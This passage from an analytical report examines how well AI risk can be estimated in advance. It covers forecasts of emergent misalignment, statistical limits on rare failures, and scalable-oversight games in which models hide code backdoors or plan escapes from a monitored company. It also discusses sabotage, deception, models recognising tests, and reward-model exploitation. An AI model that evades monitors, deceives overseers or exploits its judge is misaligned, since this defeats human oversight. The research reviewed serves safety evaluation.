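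Li and colleagues found perhaps stronger evidence against the idea of a single harmful character when they changed only the format of the training data. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. A harmful character should give harmful advice in either format. They also took the internal direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent instead of falling. If these models do contain one evil character, the two datasets bring it out in different ways.

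### What a developer could decide

These predictions are good enough to help decide which datasets to inspect first, which is useful to a developer with dozens of candidates and only a few people to read them. When only one of two datasets will bring out a given failure, the forecaster of Chen and colleagues ranks that one as riskier about four times in five.

Approving a dataset is harder. On a test set where the failure emerged in half the cases, the forecaster was right 69.7 percent of the time. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of case, then among 1,000 cases with the real failure rate of 22 percent, it would flag about 390, and the failure would emerge in about 40 percent of those. It would clear about 610, and the failure would still emerge in 11 percent of them. That is half the original risk, but most developers would not accept an 11 percent chance that a model becomes more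 deceptive without testing the model afterwards.

Chen and colleagues had a classifier use the forecasts to delete suspicious training examples. It removed about a quarter of 1,000 ordinary conversations, and the resulting models chose slightly fewer misaligned options than models trained on all of them. But deleting the same number of examples at random worked better on GPT-4.1, the only OpenAI model in that comparison, and most of the gains were within the range Chen and colleagues regard as negligible. When another model held long open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1 to look for worrying behaviour, filtering made no clear difference. When flattering business advice made up a tenth of the data, filtering cut the added misalignment by 26 percent in one model and 59 percent in another, so the method seems to help when the data contain a real problem.

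A more promising approach is to run the same training first on a model that takes less compute to train, much as Fermi's group tested small piles first. This was the best predictor in Hunter and colleagues' comparison. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that leading language models' AUROC rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they could see how weaker models had reacted to the same data. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model.

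A pilot run on a weaker model may not show the effect. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models but saw it in half of GPT-4.1's answers. Developers have no rule for how emergent misalignment grows with a model's ability, so its absence in a pilot is weak evidence about a much stronger model. The five "strong" models in Chen and colleagues' test were weaker than the models making the forecasts, so the test did not cover forecasts about models stronger than the forecaster.

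The training method also limits how useful these results are. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. A run of that size takes little compute, so a developer could often skip the forecast, train the model and test it. A forecast would save far more compute in pretraining or long reinforcement learning runs, but there is little evidence for those settings, and Hunter and colleagues found that spillover from fine-tuning poorly predicts spillover from reinforcement learning.

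None of these studies gives the rate that a feasibility estimate needs. Chen and colleagues forecast whether a failure will become measurably more common, and about 15 percent of the increases they counted, excluding the harmless datasets, were smaller than one percentage point. Liu and colleagues and Hunter and colleagues predict how effects rank. A developer cannot use a ranking to show that a model sabotages fewer than one task in a thousand, and the available data could not confirm such a rate either. Even with no failures in the 426 test cases, and assuming the cases were independent, the data would show only that the true rate was probably below about 0.7 percent.

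Hunter and colleagues advise developers to repeat their safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, including training for traits that seem harmless. The forecasting results so far do not justify skipping these evaluations.

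## What tests can establish about untested situations

Developers who repeat their safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, as Hunter and colleagues advise, still see only a sample of what a model will do in use. Learning theory, the mathematics of drawing conclusions from examples, shows how much such a sample can establish. It describes situations with a distribution, which specifies how often each one occurs. If a developer draws test cases at random from a distribution, the results put an upper limit on the model's failure rate across the whole distribution, including untested cases. The developer does not need to know how the model works, and the limit does not depend on the model's size.

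### No failures in n tests

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases, and a developer draws n cases independently and tests them. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). It drops to 5 percent when

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n independent trials would all succeed less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate.

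After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 percent, so a model that people use a billion times could still fail a million times. The true number may be zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to distinguish zero from a million. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion takes about three billion clean tests. That would cost $30 million at an assumed one cent per test, which a large company could pay, but $30 billion at an assumed $10 per test for long tasks that someone has to check.

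The 3/n limit on the failure rate also requires the developer to choose the model before drawing the tests. If a developer runs 1,000 candidate models through the same n tests and releases one with a clean record, that record may be luck. Accounting for this selection raises the limit to (ln 1,000 + ln 20)/n, or about 10/n.

Training chooses among far more candidates than that. For a network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 78 billion. By the same formula, an error below 1 percent is guaranteed only after nearly 8 trillion training examples without a mistake. Real networks generalise from far fewer, so this bound doesn't help predict how they will turn out. Fresh tests give a much tighter limit, but they can only audit a finished model, not estimate feasibility beforehand.

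### Aligned-PAC learning

Learning theorists call guarantees of this kind "probably approximately correct", or PAC, because the error is probably small. A PAC guarantee applies to one way of scoring a model on one distribution. It does not rule out that the score measures the wrong thing.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposes a way to analyze that possibility with the same mathematics. Its main example is a network that learns to drive by imitating people. Model A predicts human steering on wide, empty roads slightly better than model B but handles rare hazards worse. Because hazards are so rare, A gets the better average score, although it is far more dangerous.

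One approach is to replace a single score with many separate requirements, called proxies. Each proxy consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one proxy might limit the probability of a collision in hazardous scenes, and another the error in imitating human drivers on ordinary roads. The model either satisfies each requirement or violates it, so better steering on empty roads can't make up for too many collisions.

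The requirements themselves then form a distribution, from which a developer can draw at random. A requirement now plays the part that a single test case played before, and the failure rate is the probability that the model violates a randomly drawn requirement. The simplest certificate works as follows:

1. Fix the model.
2. Draw N requirements independently.
3. For each one, draw k fresh examples and average the model's loss on them.
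4. Accept the model only if it meets the threshold on every requirement.

The sample sizes are

k = ln 2 / (2γ²) and N = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

where γ is the margin by which the model may miss a threshold without counting as a violation, ε is the tolerable share of violated requirements, and δ is the risk of wrongly accepting a bad model. For a margin of 0.05 on a loss that runs from 0 to 1, a tolerable share of 1 percent and a 5 percent risk, k is 139 and N is 600, or 83,400 examples in all. The 600 is twice the 300 that the 3/n rule would give, because 139 examples are enough to catch a violated requirement only half the time.

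A model that violates more than 1 percent of the requirements by more than the margin then passes all 600 checks at most one time in twenty. This is a real guarantee, and 83,400 examples is an affordable number. But the margin is loose for safety. If the threshold is a 1 percent chance of collision, a margin of 0.05 lets through a model that collides 6 percent of the time. Cutting the margin to 0.001 raises k to 346,574 and the total to about 208 million examples. (The formula is a general one and wasteful for rare events. If a requirement tolerates no failures at all, 693 examples are enough to catch a failure rate of one in a thousand half the time.)

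Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate what they call the mis-alignment gap, the difference between a model's average violation on all requirements and on those used in training. They square each violation, so a model that misses every threshold by 0.1 scores only 0.01. Their simplest method for estimating the gap to within ε uses

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

At a 5 percent risk, an accuracy of 0.1 takes 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. An accuracy of 0.01, enough to notice that uniform miss, takes 350,563 requirements with 100 examples each, and as many examples again for the training requirements, for a total of 70 million. A method that combines many small checks with a few thorough ones makes the number of examples grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, where ε is the accuracy. That rate is provably the best possible in the worst case, so better mathematics will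 not reduce the number of examples much further.

All of this assumes that the developer draws the test requirements independently from the same distribution as the requirements that matter. A requirement that nobody would think to include has probability zero in the developer's distribution, so no number of draws will produce it. The designers of Castle Bravo could have checked thousands of requirements without including one about lithium-7. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing the distribution is an open problem. They suggest having an AI system generate requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. The distribution also determines how much each requirement counts. If the 1 percent of requirements that a model may violate includes the one about collisions, the certificate provides little assurance.

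They also propose a training method, which trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements on which that model did badly, trains another, and so on. The finished system picks one of these models at random for each use. The method satisfies all the training requirements if some single model could do so with some margin and each training run comes close enough to the best possible result. For 600 requirements and a slack of 0.1, their bound requires about 30,000 rounds, each producing a trained model. Fewer might be enough in practice, but no developer could train a frontier system even a hundred times. The guarantee also covers only the average over the models, so an individual model could be bad.

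Estimating feasibility would require knowing how many requirements a system must be trained on before its success carries over to unseen ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave that question open, and note that even in ordinary learning the known bounds are often too loose to explain how well neural networks generalise.

### Extrapolating from near misses

The 3/n rule uses only whether the model failed each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) got more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so its answer to the same question varies. A question that it nearly always refuses may still draw a harmful answer one time in ten thousand. The paper calls the probability of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability.

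They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of questions grows. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods from a few decades of records, suggests that the score

−ln(−ln p)

of the worst question should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. In simpler terms, if the worst probability is 10^(−x), each tenfold increase in questions multiplies x by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a probability of one in a million (x = 6) and the worst of 1,000 has one in ten thousand (x = 4). The factor is 2/3, so the forecast for 10,000 questions is x = 2.67, or 0.2 percent, and for 100,000 questions it is x = 1.78, or 1.7 percent. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

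Jones and colleagues' main experiments used 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a model wrote 100,000 questions meant to elicit instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000, and in one experiment with up to 500,000. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model various jobs and personalities, and forecast how often it would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or similar options in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test questions rather than just the top ten.

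The table gives the typical factor by which each method missed, converted from the average errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity forecast | Top ten scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst question about a substance | 50 | 250 |
| Share of such questions above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 300 |
| Probability for the worst system prompt, when none in the test set had tipped the model | 1.5 | 1.9 |
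| Share of system prompts that tip the model into a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

Although the typical miss was a factor of 50, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst question fell within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those based on the bell curve. Jones and colleagues consider forecasts that are too low the dangerous kind of error because they falsely reassure developers.

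In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues scored the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which can be computed in a single pass. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst probability would exceed one half.

The longest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude. A developer with 1,000 test questions and a billion expected uses would need to extrapolate over six. Jones and colleagues think the method would work at such scales, but they could not check, because finding the true answer would take billions of questions.

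In the invented example above, the line reaches a probability of one half at one question in about 2.4 billion. That estimate could be far off, because ten points typically fix the slope of such a line only to within about a third. A slope a third steeper would give one question in 60 million, and a slope a third shallower would give one in nearly 4 trillion. A product that handles a billion questions a day would get about sixteen such questions a day in the first case and about one every ten years in the second.

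### Estimating rare outputs from inside the network

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a version of the problem small enough to check by brute force. Wu and Hilton took three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or jumbled English words. They measured how often a given token was the model's top choice for what comes next by running 4.3 billion inputs through each model for each kind of text. They then picked tokens whose true probability lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain testing would usually not produce the chosen token, and the 3/n rule would then show only that its probability is below about one in 22,000.

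Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the rare token more likely, sample from those inputs, and then scale down the count of successes to correct for the oversampling. If an input comes up a thousand times as often in the search as in the original distribution, each success on it counts as a thousandth of a success.

Another method can estimate the token's probability without finding an input that produces it. It records the network's activations just before the output on 65,000 real runs and splits each run's activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion synthetic runs. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

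The next table gives the typical factor by which each method missed, converted from Wu and Hilton's squared errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, one token position at a time | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 6 | 6 | 5 |

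The best method was therefore off by a factor of four to six on events as rare as one in a billion. That would be good enough for many decisions. But every method looks more accurate than it would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. The events were also single tokens. They point out that the behaviour people worry about involves long chains of output or action, and that anyone concerned about one token could filter it out.

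They still prefer the activation approach in the long run, because searching for a bad input fails when the input is hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. A search would find no such input, giving an estimate of zero, but treating the output as random gives the right probability immediately.

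Later work supports this worry about searching. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the methods on the same models without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to the independence assumption, since uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and activations have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

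The new method reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations drawn from a fitted distribution, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten survives each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. The method's estimates were less biased than those of the older methods but varied more from token to token. Under a score that treats high and low errors alike, it did better than the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. Under a score that penalises underestimates heavily, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. For a catastrophic failure, a developer would probably choose recombination and accept the false alarms.

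The true values are uncertain for events this rare, because an event with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Other groups have moved towards realistic cases. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who estimate how often a model gives a harmful full-length answer to a fixed question. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers and correct the estimate for the steering, which takes far fewer samples than plain testing. Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the probabilities from the network's parameters without sampling, and their results are sometimes more accurate than sampling. This is the closest of these methods to what Peierls did, but so far it covers only wide, untrained networks with random parameters.

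### When the situations change

Every limit so far applies to the distribution the tests were drawn from. If some situations are up to w times as common in use as in testing, the limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to as much as w × 3/n. Suppose requests to delete files make up one test in a thousand but one use in ten, so that w is 100. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate in use could still be 10 percent if the model mishandled every such request and the tests happened to include none. For a situation that cannot come up in testing at all, w is infinite and this method gives no limit.

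The CoinRun agents show the same thing in practice. An agent that ran right could have passed a billion tests on the training levels, and those tests would have established that it almost never failed when the coin was at the right-hand end.

Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and those asked in real use come from the same distribution, and suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release. But they note that attackers change their questions in response to the model, and that users find new things to do with it. A model that recognises tests would cause a shift between testing and use even if the questions matched exactly.

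A developer might still predict performance after a shift by examining how the network works. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues tried this with image classifiers in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (September 2026; OOD means "out of distribution"). They extracted circuits, the small sets of neurons and connections responsible for most of the network's processing of a particular class of image. If a network recognises dogs through much the same circuit in photographs and in paintings, they reasoned, it should also recognise them in sketches. If the circuit changes between photographs and paintings, or the circuits for dogs and horses become similar, the network probably won't.

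The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. For example, if two classes have same-class similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the similarities between the classes are 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60.

They calculated the score for 48 classifiers, covering every combination of four network designs, four training objectives and three ways of limiting overfitting. They trained each classifier on all but one style of image, then compared the ranking by score with the ranking by accuracy on the missing style. PACS, the smallest of the three image collections, has 7 classes in 4 styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). DomainNet, the largest, has 345 classes in 6 styles. The table gives the rank correlations.

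| Basis of the prediction | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits compared across training styles | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-back images in the training styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of activations across training styles | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

On the same conversion as before, 0.88 means putting two classifiers in the right order about 85 percent of the time, and 0.79 means 80 percent. Ranking them by plain accuracy on held-back images gets the order right 77 and 72 percent of the time. Looking inside the network therefore improves on accuracy alone, and does so on all three collections, but a developer who picked the classifier with the best ordinary test score would still do fairly well.

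The circuit score needs variety in the training data. With only one training style there is nothing to compare, and the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. Banerjee and colleagues prove that ranking errors shrink in proportion to the number of styles, but the proof assumes that the styles are independent draws from one distribution of styles. Aligned-PAC learning relies on the same assumption about requirements. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that a classifier with higher accuracy after a shift has a higher circuit score, which they support only with these experiments.

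Image classification is also a favourable case, because the correct label for a dog is the same in a sketch as in a photo. In CoinRun, moving the coin changed the correct behaviour more than it changed the image. An agent that had learned to run to the right probably used much the same circuit wherever the coin was, so it would have scored highly on circuit stability.

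## How much oversight is enough

If a developer cannot predict how a system will behave in new situations, overseers have to catch its harmful actions as they happen. How good they need to be depends on how often the system attempts harm and how many successes the developer can accept. In the earlier invented example, a sabotage-prone model made ten thousand attempts and the developer could accept ten successes, so overseers had to stop 99.9 percent. In general, oversight is sufficient when

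P(oversight succeeds | capability gap, cost) ≥ 1 − (acceptable successes / expected attempts)

The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the system and its overseer, and the cost is what the developer will spend on checking.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a developer needs and the oversight it achieves. They point out that a company able to check its systems may still skip the checks to save time or money.

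Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Evidence on how well these protocols work comes from small experiments and mathematics.

### Four games between overseer and attacker

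Engels, Baek and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an attacker, and give each a rating for that game. If G is the overseer's rating and H is the attacker's, the Elo formula, here in the units used in chess, gives

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings mean even odds, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time.

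One study measured each model's general ability by its rating on Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The hypothesis was that a model's rating in a particular game depends on its general rating in three stages. A model too weak to understand the game has a fixed minimum rating. Above that level, each extra point of general rating adds a fixed number of points to the game rating. Once a model plays as well as the game allows, more general ability doesn't raise its game rating. All three stages appeared in a counting game, in which players take turns counting up by one to four and whoever says "21" wins.

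Engels and colleagues then had 15 language models play both roles in four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy by discussion and voting. Both sides improved with general ability, the villagers faster.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and a judge without access to the source material picks one. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any harder to judge.
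- In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a flaw in a correct Python program and the overseer decides whether the program contains one. Attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did.
- In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five rounds while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides who wins. Monitors improved with ability, and the escaping AIs stayed about the same.

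In the games, the effect of a capability gap depends on the task. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the attacker.

### Chains of overseers

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, until the chain reaches the system the developer wants to control. The capability gap at each step is smaller than if the first model oversaw the final system directly, but every step has to succeed.

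Suppose that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. Let D be the whole capability gap, a the overseer's advantage in the game against an attacker of equal general ability, and n the number of equal steps. In each step the attacker is D/n points more capable, so the chance that the whole chain holds is

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

As an illustration, take a gap of 400 points and an advantage of 300 for the overseer.

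| Steps | Attacker's lead in each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 points | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | −100 points | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | −167 points | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | −200 points | 76% | 33% |

Two steps work best for a 400-point gap. Oversight would probably fail in a single step, but each of two smaller steps would probably succeed. Adding more steps makes each one more likely to succeed, but not by enough to offset the extra chances to fail. Doubling the gap to 800 points makes four steps the best choice and squares the overall chance of success, cutting it from 41 percent to 17 percent.

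If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability (a = 0), a single step is more likely to succeed than a chain. With x = 10^(D/400n), the chance of success is 1/(1 + x)ⁿ for n steps and 1/(1 + xⁿ) for one, and (1 + x)ⁿ is larger than 1 + xⁿ whenever n is above 1. At the other extreme, when attackers almost never win, Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps is D × ln 10 / 400, or about one for every 174 points of D.

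A developer would use the formula in reverse, choosing a target success rate and solving for the advantage the overseer needs. To stop 99.9 percent of attempts across a gap of 400 points, the best choice is again two steps, and the overseer needs an advantage of about 1,520 points. With that advantage, the overseer would lose to an attacker of equal ability only about once in 6,300 tries.

If overseers gain more from ability than attackers do, each link in a long chain is safer than the last. Suppose overseers gain a full point in the game for every point of general ability and attackers gain only half a point, with the same starting advantage of 300 points and steps of 200. The links then succeed 76, 85, 91 and 95 percent of the time, and so on. The chance that all of them succeed never falls below about 52 percent, however long the chain. If both sides gain equally, that chance falls towards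 zero as the chain grows. When the gap is very large, the ratio of the two slopes matters more than the starting advantage, as long as neither side's skill levels off.

For the four real games, Engels and colleagues used the slopes they had measured and picked the best number of steps for a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Overseer succeeds | Overseer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
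| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Success rates fall further when the target is stronger, and Engels and colleagues report that they approach zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. In three of the games, overseers gained more from ability than attackers did, so the early steps in the chain of oversight must lower the chance of success too much for that advantage to make up for it.

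### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues propose that, with more realistic games, the failure rate could estimate the probability that a vastly capable AI escapes human control, a probability they call the Compton constant. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Arthur Compton later put the odds of an atomic bomb igniting the air at slightly less than one in three million, though Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal. The physicists' written argument relied on a safety margin rather than a probability.

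The same Guardian report gives the estimate of 90 percent for advanced AI, made by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the paper's four authors. He urged every company building such systems to calculate the constant for itself. His number most likely comes from the failure rate in Backdoor Code and Wargames. In a later debate hosted by Liron Shapira, Tegmark said that control failed 92 percent of the time in his group's most optimistic scenario. That doesn't match the published results, where oversight fails 48 percent of the time in the most favourable game, Debate, at a gap of 400 points. He may have meant a larger gap, but he gave no derivation.

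Tegmark debated Dean Ball, who helped draft the American government's AI Action Plan. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at far below 1 percent. He argued that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have released it either if they had known what it did. Ball did not base his estimate on a calculation, so better measurements could not correct it.

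Tegmark calculates his estimate from only one of the three factors in the formula for a class of failure, how often overseers miss an attempt. The games don't measure the other two, because Engels and colleagues instruct every attacker to attack. A 90 percent oversight failure rate means a 90 percent chance of losing control only if the system almost certainly has a bad goal and acts on it, and a single missed attempt is enough to lose control.

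The estimate also has no unit of time. The American aviation standard that Engels and colleagues cite is a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour of flight, and the benchmark for reactor-core damage is also a rate over time. A Compton constant would need a similar unit, such as a year of operation, to be comparable with a tolerable risk. Repeated attempts can favor either the overseer or the attacker. An overseer who catches only one attempt in ten will probably catch a persistent attacker within twenty attempts, but most of the earlier attempts will have succeeded.

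The method meets the five conditions for a feasibility estimate better than the number does. It yields a threshold, such as the largest gap at which oversight still stops 99 percent of attempts. A developer could calculate that threshold before building the stronger system, using ratings that other laboratories could remeasure. A large error in the ratings would not change the conclusion, because none of the four games comes within a factor of a thousand of what regulators accept in aviation. But the method does not estimate the cost of oversight, and the conclusion applies only to the games, not to the oversight that a company would use.

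The games differ from real oversight in several ways. In Backdoor Code, the flaws were mostly simple conditional statements in single files, which a human reviewer would usually notice. In Wargames, the attacker wins if the narrator, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges that its escape plan worked. The narrator tends to repeat certain storylines. For example, a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, whom the AI usually tries to manipulate, appears in about 12 percent of the transcripts. Describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out, and Engels and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the high escape rates.

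The extrapolation may be a more serious weakness. The listed models have general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a span of 274 points, so no pair had a gap of 400. In Backdoor Code, the strongest attackers did not do much better than even odds against the weakest overseers. The predicted success rate of 10 percent therefore comes from extending the fitted lines to a model stronger than any in the experiment, and it assumes that neither line levels off. Such lines do level off in the paper's own counting game. The estimate would be too pessimistic if the attacker's line leveled off first, and too optimistic if the overseer's did.

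Some of the errors instead make oversight look more reliable than it is. Engels and colleagues note that models told to deceive may be less dangerous than models that became deceptive through training. They also tested each step separately, but in a real chain an undetected flaw in one overseer could weaken all the later ones. A 400-point gap is also modest for a system described as vastly capable, since two models released within about a year and a half of each other differ by 274 points.

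"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" makes more cautious claims than Tegmark does. It describes the work as a small first step and leaves open whether scalable oversight will succeed, because the answer depends on slopes that nobody has measured for the methods developers plan to use. Measuring them would take many more games but no new theory. The method resembles Peierls's formula for critical mass before anyone had a good cross-section, except that nobody has yet shown that the oversight formula is right.

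### Turning checks into a price

If checks are independent, the cost of oversight is simple to estimate. An overseer that catches one attempt in ten on each check will catch 99 percent of attempts after 44 checks and 99.9 percent after 66, at 66 times the cost of a single check. But if each check also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of innocent actions, 66 checks will flag nearly half of all innocent actions.

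Independence is also the weakest assumption, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things, and 66 of them may catch little more than one. In Backdoor Code, the overseer took a majority vote of five judgments, but the result was still limited by that model's understanding of the code. Nobody has a general law for how much each additional check adds. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) makes the related criticism that the oversight scaling laws relate success to the capability gap without a theory of how to allocate limited checking.

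*The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the timing of checks as a game in which the system chooses when to ask for permission and the human chooses when to supervise. It proves that, under certain conditions on the game's structure, a system can learn to minimise oversight without becoming less safe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method that sets how cautious an agent must be while it is in use, with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee relies on conformal methods, which in their standard form need past cases to resemble future ones, so it is weakest in new situations.

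If AI systems do more of the research themselves, a developer also needs to know how the price changes over time. In a model from *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a fixed share θ of the research labour goes to oversight and the rest to capability. The labour grows with capability, A, because the AI systems supply it. If S is the state of oversight, the two grow as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β) and dS/dt = S^(1 − β_S) × (θA)^(λ_S)

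Here λ measures how much extra labour helps capability research and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. λ_S and β_S are the same quantities for oversight research. Dividing one equation by the other and solving shows that oversight keeps pace in the long run only if

λ_S − β_S ≥ λ − β

The exponent does not depend on the share θ. In one of the paper's illustrations, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If λ_S and β_S both equal 1, oversight S grows as capability A to the power 0.61, so a hundredfold rise in A brings only a 17-fold rise in S. Doubling the oversight budget doubles S at every level of A but leaves the exponent at 0.61, so the ratio of S to A still falls as A grows. The paper warns that using this ratio to measure adequate oversight is an assumption, and recommends measuring the exponents of oversight research as well as its budget.

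### How much pressure a learned judge can take

In training, the overseer is often a reward model, and a developer can use the law of Gao, Schulman and Hilton to predict how hard it can optimise against that model before true quality declines. The law covers a narrower question than the Compton constant, but is supported by much better data.

Their reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The distance d in their formulas is the square root of the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the optimised ones. When a developer simply generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the divergence is

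d² ≈ ln n − (n − 1)/n

True quality, d(α − βd), peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the divergence. If the peak for some reward model is at d = 2, the divergence there is 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from more answers raises the reward model's score but lowers true quality. If a larger reward model moves the peak to d = 2.5, the developer can choose from about 1,400 answers before true quality starts to fall, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows a choice among almost ten times as many answers.

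Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger language models gained less from the same optimisation but did not over-optimise more than smaller ones.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. These methods also degrade as training moves further from the starting model, and similar curves fit them. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously. This almost eliminated the decline when the developer picked the best of many answers, and reduced it in reinforcement learning. The law therefore describes a particular kind of judge, and a developer who changes the judge has to measure the coefficients again.

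Of the answers to "how much is enough", this law comes closest to meeting the five conditions. It gives a threshold that a developer can calculate beforehand from small runs and convert into the computing power needed for a larger reward model. But these experiments used another model as the "truth", and that model has its own weaknesses. The optimised system also exploited its judge's errors without planning to, and nobody has established that the curves hold for a system that recognises its judge and plans around it.

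### How little a judge needs to read

Complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems take, gives a different estimate. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of work can settle far harder questions than by checking a written answer.

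Debate reduces the judge's work by narrowing the dispute. Suppose an AI system claims that a calculation of a million steps ends in a certain result, and its opponent says the result is wrong. If they disagree about the state of the calculation at the halfway point, the dispute moves to the first half, and otherwise it moves to the second. Each round halves the disputed part, so after about 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check. A calculation of a trillion steps needs only 40 rounds.

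The original proof allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their protocols, the honest debater has to do only somewhat more work than the calculation requires, even if the dishonest one can do vastly more. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the calculation. The result also covers calculations that depend on uncertain human judgments, as long as small changes in those judgments do not change the answer much.

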